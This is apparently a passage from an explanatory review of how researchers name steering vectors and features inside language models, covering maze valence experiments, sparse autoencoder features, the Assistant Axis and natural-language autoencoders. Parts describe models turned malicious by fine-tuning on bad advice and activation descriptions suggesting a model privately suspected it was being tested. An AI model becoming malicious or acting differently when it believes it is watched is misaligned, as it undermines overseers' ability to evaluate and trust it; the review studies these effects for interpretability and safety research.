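| Bad announcement | 41% |
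| Good announcement | 24% |
| Steering with the direction, natural size | 3.8% |
| Steering with a random direction, natural size | At most 1% |
| Steering with the direction, six times natural size | 50% |
| Steering with a random direction, six times natural size | 3–4% |

Steering clearly has an effect, but it is small compared with the effect of an announcement. Half the moves changed at the strongest setting, so a researcher who tried only that setting might have concluded that the model relies on this direction to choose its moves.

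Removing the direction left the effect of the announcement almost intact, which suggests that the effect depends little on the direction. Games with a good announcement and games with a bad one differed in 31.3% of the moves before the wind, and in 30.3% with the direction removed. The removal did affect the model's play, changing 8.2% of individual moves.

Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, while removal tests whether the model needs it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how an intervention can work through a pathway that is normally dormant. Consider a small network of the same kind, with input $x$ and output $y$:

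$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \quad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

This network's output comes from $h_3$ alone, because $h_1$ has no effect on it and $h_2$ is always 0. But the direction (1, 1, 0) would pass the usual tests, since its reading rises with $x$, and adding (2, 2, 0) when $x$ is 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. Removing the direction can also mislead. When $x$ is 1, removal leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0, although the network never used the direction.

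Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that researchers disagree about whether dormant pathways explain the best-known published case. They found another reason not to be impressed by a large effect. In one small model, changing a single learned direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The effects of separate parts of an activation roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the other way, as in 3 − 2 = 1. The excess came largely from training the direction to have a big effect. Difference-in-means vectors aren't trained this way, but choosing the layer with the best steering score may favour inflated effects to a lesser degree.

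A steering vector's effect also depends on its length. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied steering vectors that made models do simple language tasks, such as translating words into Spanish. The vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in activation in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. When shortened to the length of that natural change, they did very little.

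Like the maze direction, a "preference vector" in Gemma-3-27B steers the model without being necessary to it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found the vector by predicting which of two tasks the model would choose. Adding it to one task and subtracting it from the other could move the chance of choosing the first from about 1% to about 99%, but removing it left 98–99% of choices unchanged. They think the model probably spreads its preferences over many directions, so removing one has little effect. They also mention that a single direction may be too small a part of the activation to matter, but this is harder to accept because removing a random direction changed more of the choices.

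The same kind of redundancy could explain the maze result. Li and colleagues removed the direction only at the token where the model chooses its move, so the model could still recover the announcement from earlier tokens. The model may therefore still use valence, but the result removes the main reason to think it does so through this direction.

### After training in the maze

Li and colleagues then trained a copy of Qwen3-4B with Han and colleagues' method and repeated the tests. As in the original work, the copy's reward and punishment vectors pointed in almost opposite directions.

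| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Signal kept, number → sentence | 87% | 97% |
| Signal kept, announced → unannounced, with a number | 24% | 40% |
| Growth in the gap before the wind (standard deviations) | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Share of the prediction of future reward | 3–4% | 30–38% |
| Reduction in the announcement's effect when the direction is removed at three layers | 2% | 19% |

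Training made the direction much more relevant to reward and to the model's choices. But the reading still depended on history, and it no longer grew before the wind. The link to future reward is also weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the full prediction explained only about a quarter of the variance. The direction supplied about 10 percentage points of that in one set of games and 9 in the other.

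These figures come from one training run. In a second run, with smaller batches and a different schedule, the direction's share of the prediction reached only 9%, just under the threshold. Training can evidently make a direction match its label more closely, but how closely may depend on details unrelated to valence.

### Rejecting the label or revising the theory

Li and colleagues conclude that the direction is related to value but does not measure the valence of an outcome independently of its history. It could still be a valence direction if expectations are part of valence, and there are good reasons to think they are.

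People's feelings often depend on expectations in this way. *Balancing Prediction and Surprise* cites a study of university students whose feelings about their marks depended more on the gap between the mark and their expectations than on the mark itself. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated the size of a reward from its probability in a learning game and found that happiness followed errors in predicting the probability. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as negative while experience increasingly violates an agent's expectations.

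A standard model of happiness shows what this would mean for the maze. In the version given in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, happiness after a series of gambles is

$$H_t = w_0 + w_1 \sum_{j \le t} \gamma^{t-j}\, \text{EV}_j + w_2 \sum_{j \le t} \gamma^{t-j}\, \text{RPE}_j$$

Here EV is the expected value of a gamble, RPE is the reward prediction error (the outcome minus that expected value), and $\gamma$ makes older events count for less. Suppose only the wind matters and no event has been discounted yet. An announced good wind has an expected value of 15 and no prediction error, so it adds $15w_1$ to happiness. An unannounced good wind has an expected value of about 0 and a prediction error of 15, so it adds $15w_2$. Bad winds subtract the same amounts. The happiness gap between good and bad winds is therefore $30w_1$ with an announcement and $30w_2$ without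 one, and even a perfect happiness direction would fail the history test unless the two weights were equal.

That gives a defender of the label a way out, but it doesn't fit the results very well. If surprise matters more than expectation, $w_2$ is larger and unannounced outcomes should be further apart. In both Qwen models, it was the announced outcomes that were easier to separate, with AUCs of 0.83 against 0.67 and 0.69. GPT-oss-20B went slightly the other way, at 0.89 against 0.94. (AUC measures how much the readings overlap and not how far apart they are, so this is only a rough test of the formula.)

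Theories of emotion based on appraisal, a person's interpretation of a situation, allow even more variation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that people construct an emotion anew each time, so different patterns for the same emotion are normal. Williams also accepts that context changes valence, as when food stops being pleasant after a large meal, but adds that someone who knows the context should be able to predict the response. Without that condition, no reading could count against the label. A researcher who wants to call the maze direction "valence" should therefore choose a theory of how expectation affects valence before running the test, and give up the label if the readings contradict that theory.

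Other labels are possible too. A model could track what it prefers, or judge that an outcome is valuable, without being in a good or bad state. Williams gives the example of a calm chess player, who can follow how well a game is going without feeling much about it. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises another possibility about emotion vectors, that such directions mainly reflect the kind of situation the model is in. The label "has learned that it is gaining or losing points" would fit the maze results about as well as "valence" does.

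### The category in the contrast

Li and colleagues kept emotional vocabulary out of the maze, which improved their tests because they could count moves instead of asking a judge about valence. But they compared gaining points with losing them because people regard one as good and the other as bad. The everyday category thus determined which events they compared, much as it determines what the texts say in the persona vector recipe. The vector still contains whatever else distinguishes those events.

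The researchers ruled out some of these other differences, for example by switching which symbols added and subtracted points. The direction still worked in every model with a strong enough signal. However, as with theatrical tone in the toy model, they could only rule out differences they had thought of.

Building the contrast from feelings instead of events raises a similar doubt. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, made a valence vector from short passages about states such as contentment and dread. They had a model write about two meaningless "zones" and applied the vector while it processed the text about one of them. They then turned the steering off and had the model choose a zone. It was more likely to choose the steered zone after positive steering and less likely after negative steering, even when the visible text was identical. But the effect was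 about as large when the text about the zones described another person's visit. The model seems to have treated the vector as information about the zone, so "good place" may be a better name than "good state".

Two directions with the same everyday name may also have little in common. Han and colleagues compared their welfare axis with the valence dimension of a set of emotion vectors, and Williams reports a cosine of only 0.12. The reward and punishment vectors fell on the expected sides of the valence dimension, but a researcher could not use that dimension and the welfare axis interchangeably.

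Li and colleagues' maze relies on the assumption that points are good. They tell the model which tiles add points and which subtract them, but never tell it to aim for a high score. A version in which the lowest score wins, as in golf, would test this assumption. The direction should then give its high reading when the wind takes 15 points away if it represents good outcomes, or when the wind adds 15 points if it represents a rising score.

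## Features found first and named afterwards

Li and colleagues decided to compare gaining points with losing them before they looked inside the model. Researchers can also start by having a program find many directions with no trait in mind. They then pick out the ones that matter for some behaviour, and only after that try to say what each one represents.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Given an activation $h$, it computes

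$$f = \sigma(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m + b'$$

The first formula gives each direction $d_i$ a strength $f_i$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. The second multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts the directions and the other numbers until $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$ across a large body of text. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature. A text activates a feature when the strength is above zero.

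According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of concept vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find a set of vectors that would make this roughly true. The training requires no trait word, description or judge, but someone still has to name the resulting features.

Some researchers think this extra network is unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can understand most of a model's own neurons without untangling them first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use neurons to detect harmful text and to steer open models. They choose the neurons partly by automated descriptions of what activates them, so their method raises much the same question about names.

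### Features that bad advice weakened

A model fine-tuned on bad advice about one narrow topic can become malicious on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) used an SAE to look for the cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 post by Tom Dupré la Tour, continues that work.

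The SAE has about two million features and comes from a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that OpenAI had not yet trained to act as an assistant. The researchers measured each feature's strength on a small set of open-ended prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and ranked the features by the change:

$$\Delta_i = \text{average } f_i \text{ after} - \text{average } f_i \text{ before}$$

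The earlier paper studied the features that rose most and found several related to malicious characters. Dupré la Tour studied the 1,000 that fell most. He added each back into the misaligned models, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and listed the ten that best restored good behaviour.

He then interpreted those ten features, partly by hand and partly with GPT-5. Seven related to answering questions, explaining things or giving advice. Another, which activates on grief-filled notices, was named "sad news", although it makes a malicious model behave well. The name describes the texts that activate the feature, which can be quite different from the feature's effect on the output.

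The feature that fell most, #-1, also had the strongest effect. Adding it brought the rates of misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models, while each of the other nine made answers less coherent. GPT-5 described the web documents that most activated the feature as "instructional explanatory content". Dupré la Tour named this feature "assistant persona".

### From explanatory content to an assistant persona

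The table compares how well the evidence fits a label based on GPT-5's description and the label that Dupré la Tour chose.

| Evidence about the feature | "Explanatory prose" | "Assistant persona" |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional web documents activate it most | Expected | Possible, if the assistant writes like them |
| The nearest output tokens include "Generally", "Suggestions" and "Depends", but also "MVC" | Mostly expected | Possible |
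| In chats, it is strongest on the token that opens the assistant's reply | Possible, since an explanation often follows | Expected |
| It responds slightly to "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and "you" in the user's message | Not expected | Expected |
| Adding it makes answers clear and practical, and subtracting it makes them whimsical | Expected | Possible |
| It ranks ninth among features that are stronger when the model answers as an assistant than as a user | Possible | Expected, perhaps with a higher rank |

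Most of this evidence fits both labels, because an assistant spends much of its time explaining things. The main evidence for "assistant persona" comes from the chats, where no other feature in the SAE activates as strongly on the token that opens a reply. That activation might also be preparation for an explanation. The responses to "ChatGPT" and "you" are harder to attribute to explanatory prose, since both words refer to the assistant and neither explains anything, but these responses are weak.

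The SAE learned its directions from the base model, so this one existed before OpenAI trained GPT-4o as an assistant. The feature may have represented explanatory prose at first and become part of how the assistant behaves through later training. In that case, GPT-5's description would fit what the feature originally represented, and Dupré la Tour's name would fit its later use.

Researchers could test which label fits by comparing the feature's strength on two new texts, a nonsense poem that the assistant writes on request and a user's message explaining how to repair a boiler. The feature should be stronger on the poem if it represents "assistant persona", and stronger on the repair instructions if it represents "explanatory prose".

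A partial replication from 2025 found related features in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after both models were trained on bad medical advice. In Qwen, one feature responded to fictional villains such as Sauron and another to descriptions of cruelty and torture. These two features resemble the toy model's theatrical tone and cruelty, which a difference-in-means vector could easily combine. Removing ten such features from each model made misaligned answers rarer but did not eliminate them. Many of the features also strengthened, though less, in a model trained on good medical advice, so strengthening alone doesn't show that a feature is related to malice.

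### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues found a similar contrast in three open models. They named 275 roles in their prompts but did not specify which differences between the roles mattered. They computed between 377 and 463 vectors per model from the answers, because some roles produced two vectors, one for answers fully in character and one for those partly in character. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most.

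Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end of the main dimension, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at the other. The roles' positions on this dimension correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Lu and colleagues read through the roles at each end and suggested that the dimension measures distance from the assistant.

They could test this suggestion because the model's ordinary answers had not been used to find the dimension. If the label was right, those answers should lie near one end of the range. They did, 3% of the way in from the edge. On the other nine dimensions checked, the answers lay between 27% and 50% of the way in.

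The dimension still depends on the list of roles, which the researchers developed with Claude Sonnet 4. In a list that includes both reviewers and leviathans, the biggest difference between roles is likely to be something like ordinary versus fantastical. A list of office jobs would probably have a different main dimension. Lu and colleagues were also much less sure of the later dimensions. The third differed between models, and they put question marks after the names they gave it.

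For most of their experiments, the researchers used the difference in means between ordinary answers and answers fully in character, which they called the Assistant Axis, instead of the main dimension that emerged from the data. They recommend this version because the main dimension may not match the assistant in every model. The cosine between the two was above 0.71 at the middle layer. At 0.71, only about half of the squared length of one vector lies along the other, since $0.71^2 \approx 0.5$. The analysis of the roles suggested the name, but the named vector comes from a contrast the researchers chose.

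Steering far away from the assistant end often produced mystical or theatrical prose, much as subtracting OpenAI's feature produced whimsy. Two methods found a similar contrast in different models, so the contrast is less likely to be an accident of either method. "Plain, practical style" would describe it about as well as "assistant". But Lu and colleagues also gave models roles, such as lawyer, and asked them who they were. Steering slightly away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim the role as their identity, which a direction for plain style alone would not obviously do.

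### Asking a model what steering adds

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) start from a contrast set but name the features only after finding them. In one experiment, they contrasted unsafe and safe answers from an existing data set. They matched the activation at each token of an unsafe answer with the most similar activation from a safe answer, subtracted one from the other, and trained an SAE with only 16 features on the differences.

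They then steered a model with each feature on ten general instructions. GPT-5.4 compared the steered and unsteered answers and described what the steering had added. After filtering, six features remained at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. Their descriptions included exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, spreading disinformation and grooming a victim, but also claiming that a request is illegal or prohibited. An "unsafe" vector from these data could therefore include a tendency to object to unsafe requests.

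The descriptions can be narrower than the words a researcher would choose in advance. When Hiramatsu and colleagues compared medical answers with general ones, GPT-5.4 described one feature as "Frequent use of the word 'patients'". They also had a model describe the effects of ordinary difference-in-means vectors. In Qwen2.5-7B, the "unsafe" vector at layer 13 was mostly about cyberattacks, while the vector from the same contrast set at layer 20 had more varied effects. Naming both vectors after the contrast set would have hidden this difference.

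But the filtering brings the original category back, because several language models were given the topic of the data set and discarded features that seemed irrelevant to it. If a feature had made the answers more theatrical, GPT-5.4 might have described it correctly and the filter might then have removed it. Filtering makes sense for someone who wants a set of medical or safety controls. But someone checking whether the name "unsafe" is accurate would need to see the discarded features, because an unwanted difference between the groups would show up there.

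### What makes a label blind, and how to score it

A label is blind if the person or model that writes it doesn't know how the researcher found the direction, including the trait word, the contrast set and the behaviour used to rank the features. GPT-5's "instructional explanatory content" seems close to this standard, because it described documents. "Assistant persona" was not blind, because Dupré la Tour already knew that training on bad advice had weakened the feature and that restoring it made the model behave well.

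Blindness stops a label from merely repeating the researcher's guess, but a blind label can still be wrong. To score it, the researcher can give only the label to a second reader, human or model, who predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. If $a$ is the list of actual strengths and $p$ the list of predictions, the score could be their correlation:

$$\text{score} = \text{corr}(a, p)$$

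The result depends heavily on which new texts the researcher chooses. Suppose the researcher takes 50 texts that activate feature #-1 and 50 that do not, and asks the reader to sort them. Using the label "written in English", the reader might put all 100 in the active group and get 50 right. If the inactive texts were football scores and computer code, the reader could get nearly 100 right with either "explanatory prose" or "assistant persona", and the test would not help to choose between those labels. The inactive texts, and some of the active ones, have to include cases where the rival labels disagree, such as the assistant's poem and the user's repair instructions.

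EleutherAI's *Generating text using nl to simulate activations* describes a more ambitious version. If every feature had a good enough label, a language model could use the labels to predict how strongly each feature activates, replacing the SAE's first step. Researchers could then put the resulting activations back into the original model, which should behave almost as before. If it didn't, the labels might not be the cause, because the SAE itself does not reconstruct activations perfectly.

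Labels for a feature's effect on the output need a different test. Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model with each feature on 128 new instructions, and a judge scored from 0 to 2 how well the answers matched the proposed description. The description was based on different answers from the ones being scored, which improves on the persona vector method. But the judge still had the description when scoring, and a vague description could score well for several features.

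In a stricter test, a reader would see answers steered with one feature and try to pick that feature's description from a list. Seven features from the safety data survived the filtering at layer 13 of Qwen, so a reader guessing at random among their descriptions would be right about 14% of the time. Two features with interchangeable effects would be hard to tell apart, as the Kantian and utilitarian vectors were.

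### Turning activations into text

Newer tools describe an activation in ordinary sentences instead of splitting it into features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models for this at Anthropic. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for accuracy, which the researchers report as the fraction of variance explained:

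$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the recovered activation and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. The tools for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

These descriptions can serve as blind labels because nobody has to ask about a particular trait. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to such unprompted descriptions than to answers to a direct question, because a question about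 Russian would have given the describing model a hint.

However, the training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Before the main training, both halves of the tool also learn from Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be thinking about at the end of various passages of text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

People can check the claims that a description makes about the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% about particular people or things and 24% about details. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. So the broad theme deserves more trust than the particulars, as with the model's own descriptions of new words.

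*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tested whether accurate recovery of activations shows that a description is true. It trained one tool for Qwen2.5-7B from normal guesses and another from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. A judge then checked the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

| Starting guesses | FVE after training | Claims true of the text, before main training | Claims true of the text, after main training |
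|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The tool that began with false guesses recovered activations almost as well as the normal one, even though more than 99% of its claims were false. This may be because even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A third tool, which learned only from the last paragraph of each guess, where that word was discussed, reached 0.67. Main training also made the normal tool's claims less accurate. So a researcher could turn a label back into a vector, find a close match and still have the wrong label.

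The training does remove some errors. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting guess, it disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it didn't help distinguish them. False statements that vary with the text can remain because they still carry information. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so it is better evidence about the FVE score than about how often Anthropic's tools are wrong.

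A description of what a model believes is harder to check than a description of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions sometimes suggested that Claude suspected a test without saying so. To check these descriptions, the researchers steered Claude towards the idea that it was being tested, and such descriptions became more common. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the descriptions became less common or stayed at the same level. These results support using the descriptions to compare situations, although the researchers warn that the descriptions do not measure how strongly Claude believes it is in a test.

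In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that it is now more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking unseen.

These tools weren't designed specifically to name persona vectors. Feeding a persona vector directly into a verbalizer could be misleading, because verbalizers are trained on complete activations and a persona vector is the difference between two average activations. A safer method would be to collect new texts with high and low projections onto the vector, describe their activations, and ask a reader who doesn't know the trait word what distinguishes the two sets of descriptions. A model can sometimes name a vector that researchers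 add to its activations, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cautions that this may require little more than reading out the added direction.

### How everyday words return

A describer can only use words it already has. GPT-5 can label a feature "explanatory" or "assistant-like", but if the feature represents something between the two, or something with no ordinary name, GPT-5 will probably label it with the nearest familiar category. Tools that produce single tokens are even more limited. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool that reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers and then filters out spurious tokens. Such a filter helps readers, but it could also remove a strange token that correctly indicated something unfamiliar.

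The choice of how to rank features also brings everyday categories into their names. OpenAI's researchers were studying misalignment, so they ranked features by how much training on bad advice changed them, and then by how well steering with them restored good behaviour. A study of writing style might have found the same feature by training a model on poetry and looking for features that weakened. Its documents, nearest tokens and steering effects would have been the same, but a researcher would probably have named it "plain prose".

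In the open-model replication, misalignment was also part of the description step. The researchers showed Claude the texts that most activated each feature and asked for both a label and a rating of the feature's relevance to misalignment. Asking for the rating may make Claude more likely to pick out villains in the texts than, for example, exclamation marks.

Researchers could reduce this influence by having the describer label features before anyone ranks them. Labeling all two million features would be a lot of work, so they could instead mix the ten highest-ranked features with a few hundred random ones, hide the rankings, and ask for labels without mentioning misalignment. If the describer used words such as "villain" or "advice" nearly as often for the random features, those words would be weak evidence of what bad-advice training had changed.

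## Whether a direction has one correct name

Blind labels and discriminant checks can find the right name for a direction only if it has one. Results from 2026 cast doubt on whether directions do. Very different vectors seem to have the same effect on a model, a single vector can have several unrelated effects, and the vector for a trait changes with the character the model is playing.

### Different vectors with the same effect

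When a researcher adds $\alpha v$ to an activation $h$, the later layers turn the result into logits, the scores that determine how likely each possible next token is. For small changes, the logits $o$ respond roughly in proportion:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $J$, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each logit changes when each entry of the activation changes. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that $J$ may have a null space, a set of directions $v_0$ for which $J v_0 = 0$. For any of these,

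$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ change the logits identically. If the output depends on only the first two of three entries, for example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have the same effect at every strength. Venkatesh and Kurapath call such vectors non-identifiable, because nobody could work out from the model's output which one a researcher had added.

The algebra is correct, but it applies only if some direction has no effect for any prompt, and $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. If the third entry has no effect for one prompt and the second has no effect for another, the two null spaces have no direction in common. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that language models have a large shared null space, but they measured only how activations varied over 200 prompts. They found appreciable variation in only about 60 of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions. As they acknowledge,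 this does not establish which directions have no effect on the later layers. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts' activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so the number would have been small for any model of this size.

Researchers could examine the Jacobian more directly. *Power Steering*, an online post, describes a way to find the directions in one layer that most affect a later layer, using only about 15 runs of the model. This would show how much of a trait vector lies along those directions, though it would not map the null space.

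### Equal effects or weak ones

Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and sentiment. They made two vectors for each trait from the same 50 pairs of prompts. One was the difference in means, and the other was the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. Classifiers then scored the steered answers for the trait, and the researchers compared the scores using

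$$d = \frac{\text{average score with } v_1 - \text{average score with } v_2}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Values of $d$ between −0.2 and 0.2 counted as negligible. The largest $d$ was 0.25, and the sentiment pair in Llama, which had a cosine of −0.54, had a $d$ of 0.19.

As with the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, the match could come from weak steering. Suppose unsteered answers have an average formality score of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If one vector raises the average to 0.52 and the other lowers it to 0.49, then $d$ is 0.15, and the vectors count as equivalent although they have opposite effects.

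To rule this out, a researcher would compare the output steered with each vector to unsteered output, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues do by reporting the steered score minus the baseline. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering reliably moved the traits, but their tables only compare steered answers with other steered answers. They also plot scores at strengths from 0 to 3 for the difference-in-means vector, with and without a random addition, and emphasise that the two curves stay close. The curves would also stay close if steering had no effect on the scores, and the plot leaves out the vectors from the second method.

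The sentiment result gives a further reason to suspect weak effects. If two vectors of length 1 change the logits identically, they must share the part $r$ that lies outside the null space, and differ only in parts $n_1$ and $n_2$ that do nothing. Their cosine is then

$$c = \lVert r \rVert^2 + n_1 \cdot n_2 \;\ge\; 2\lVert r \rVert^2 - 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lVert r \rVert^2 \le \frac{1 + c}{2}$$

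At a cosine of −0.54, at least 77% of each vector's squared length would have to be useless. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector has much effect on sentiment. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering is unreliable when a model does not represent the target behaviour by a coherent direction. Two vectors for such a behaviour could easily be equally ineffective.

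In another experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random directions perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector. Trait scores hardly changed, with an average $d$ of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the additions were not in the null space, because they changed the logits by 54–105% as much as the original vector did. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing the vector with a random one changed the logits even more. That is to be expected, since a replacement removes the old effect as well as adding a new one. For politeness in Qwen, the vector shifted the logits by 53.14 and the random addition by 52.95. If these shifts are perpendicular, replacing one with the other should produce a change of

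$$\sqrt{53.14^2 + 52.95^2} \approx 75.0$$

and the measured change was 73.07. The additions therefore seem to have affected the output about as much as any random direction would.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the random changes to turbulence in a steady wind, because the changes alter the output without pushing the trait in any consistent direction. This is plausible, but it means the outputs differ and only the trait score stays the same. The score did change in a test on several kinds of prompt, where $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but $d$ already divides by the standard deviation.

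### Whether the label needs a unique vector

If many vectors have the same effect, a label that describes outputs can be correct for all of them. Similarly, "lowers blood pressure" can be a correct description of several drugs.

Measurement is more difficult because a steering test can't show which of two vectors better measures the trait. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3) steer the three-entry model identically, but an activation at (0, 0, 2) has a projection of 0 on the first and $6/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.90$ on the second. The null-space argument applies only to evidence from outputs, though, so a researcher with access to the activations can compare the two vectors' readings on new texts, as in the dread experiment.

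A claim about the model's own processing depends only on the part of a vector that has an effect. All the equivalent vectors share that part, which is (1, 0, 0) in the example, so the name can still refer to something definite. Non-identifiability is therefore a problem for the claim that a particular vector is the only one for a trait, but not necessarily for the trait's name.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tests the name more directly. If a steering vector represents a concept, the features a sparse autoencoder breaks it into should include the one for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four ways of making vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. This is evidence against the vectors' usual labels, but a mismatch could also mean that the feature's label is wrong.

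### One vector for four tasks

The problem with a label is more serious when its vector has several unrelated effects. John Hewitt, who helped develop neologism learning, built such a vector to challenge the linear representation hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, as Anthropic's researchers have explained it, making a feature's vector longer should make the feature more intense, and adding two vectors should combine their features. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample to each rule.

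Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a vector's entries until the model is more likely to give the desired answers. The training also penalised changes to the model's usual predictions. In the first experiment, a single direction steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards a third task unrelated to either.

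Neither result is possible if the effects are linear. The formula used earlier for Big Five vectors, $\Delta_j = \alpha\,(w_j \cdot v)$, implies that doubling the strength doubles every effect, so the vector's main effect should be the same at every positive strength. But the later layers of a model are not linear, and they can respond to a limited range of values. Let $p$ be how far steering has moved an activation along the direction, and suppose that a later layer computes

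$$f(p) = \max(0,\, p-1) - 2\max(0,\, p-2) + \max(0,\, p-3)$$

The function $f$ is 0 until $p$ reaches 1, rises to 1 at $p = 2$, and is 0 again from $p = 3$ onwards. If $f$ makes the output negative in tone, and a similar function that peaks at 5 makes it rhyme, then "negative sentiment" is a good label at strength 2 but a bad one at strength 5. Hewitt's vector may not work exactly this way, but the example shows that simple functions are enough to make the correct label depend on strength.

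Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt trained them to have strange effects and nobody would find them by comparing texts. Hewitt sees no reason to think difference-in-means vectors or sparse autoencoder features are more natural. Averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are also odd, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt invites anyone who disagrees to define naturalness in a way that excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that this may be possible.

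Better steering doesn't make a vector more natural, since a vector could steer well by putting the model in a state that no text would produce. It is fair to ask for a definition of "natural", and one option is to call a vector natural at a given strength if ordinary texts move activations about that far along it. This might exclude Hewitt's vectors, but it would also exclude some that researchers use to support labels, such as the very long ones that Shih and colleagues studied. Anyone who defends a label with this definition has to say at which strengths the label applies.

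Hewitt's experiments show that such vectors exist but not that they are common, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear. Trait vectors made by the usual recipe, such as the "careless" vector in *PERSONA*, seem more predictable, at least over a small range. Adding vectors is less reliable. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found that pairs of traits interfered when combined, even though each could be steered alone, and argues that it is misleading to think of trait vectors as sliders. This interference is still much milder than producing an unrelated third behaviour.

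To test whether one name fits an "evil" vector at every strength, a researcher could steer a model with it at ten strengths and ask readers who don't know the trait word to describe the answers at each strength. If the descriptions changed from "blunt" to "cruel" to "mystical", no single word would be right for the whole range.

### The same trait in a different character

Researchers usually make trait vectors while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, recomputed them with the model prompted to adopt other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They were also associated with differences in how the vectors steered the model and how well probes (classifiers that read a trait from activations)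 performed.

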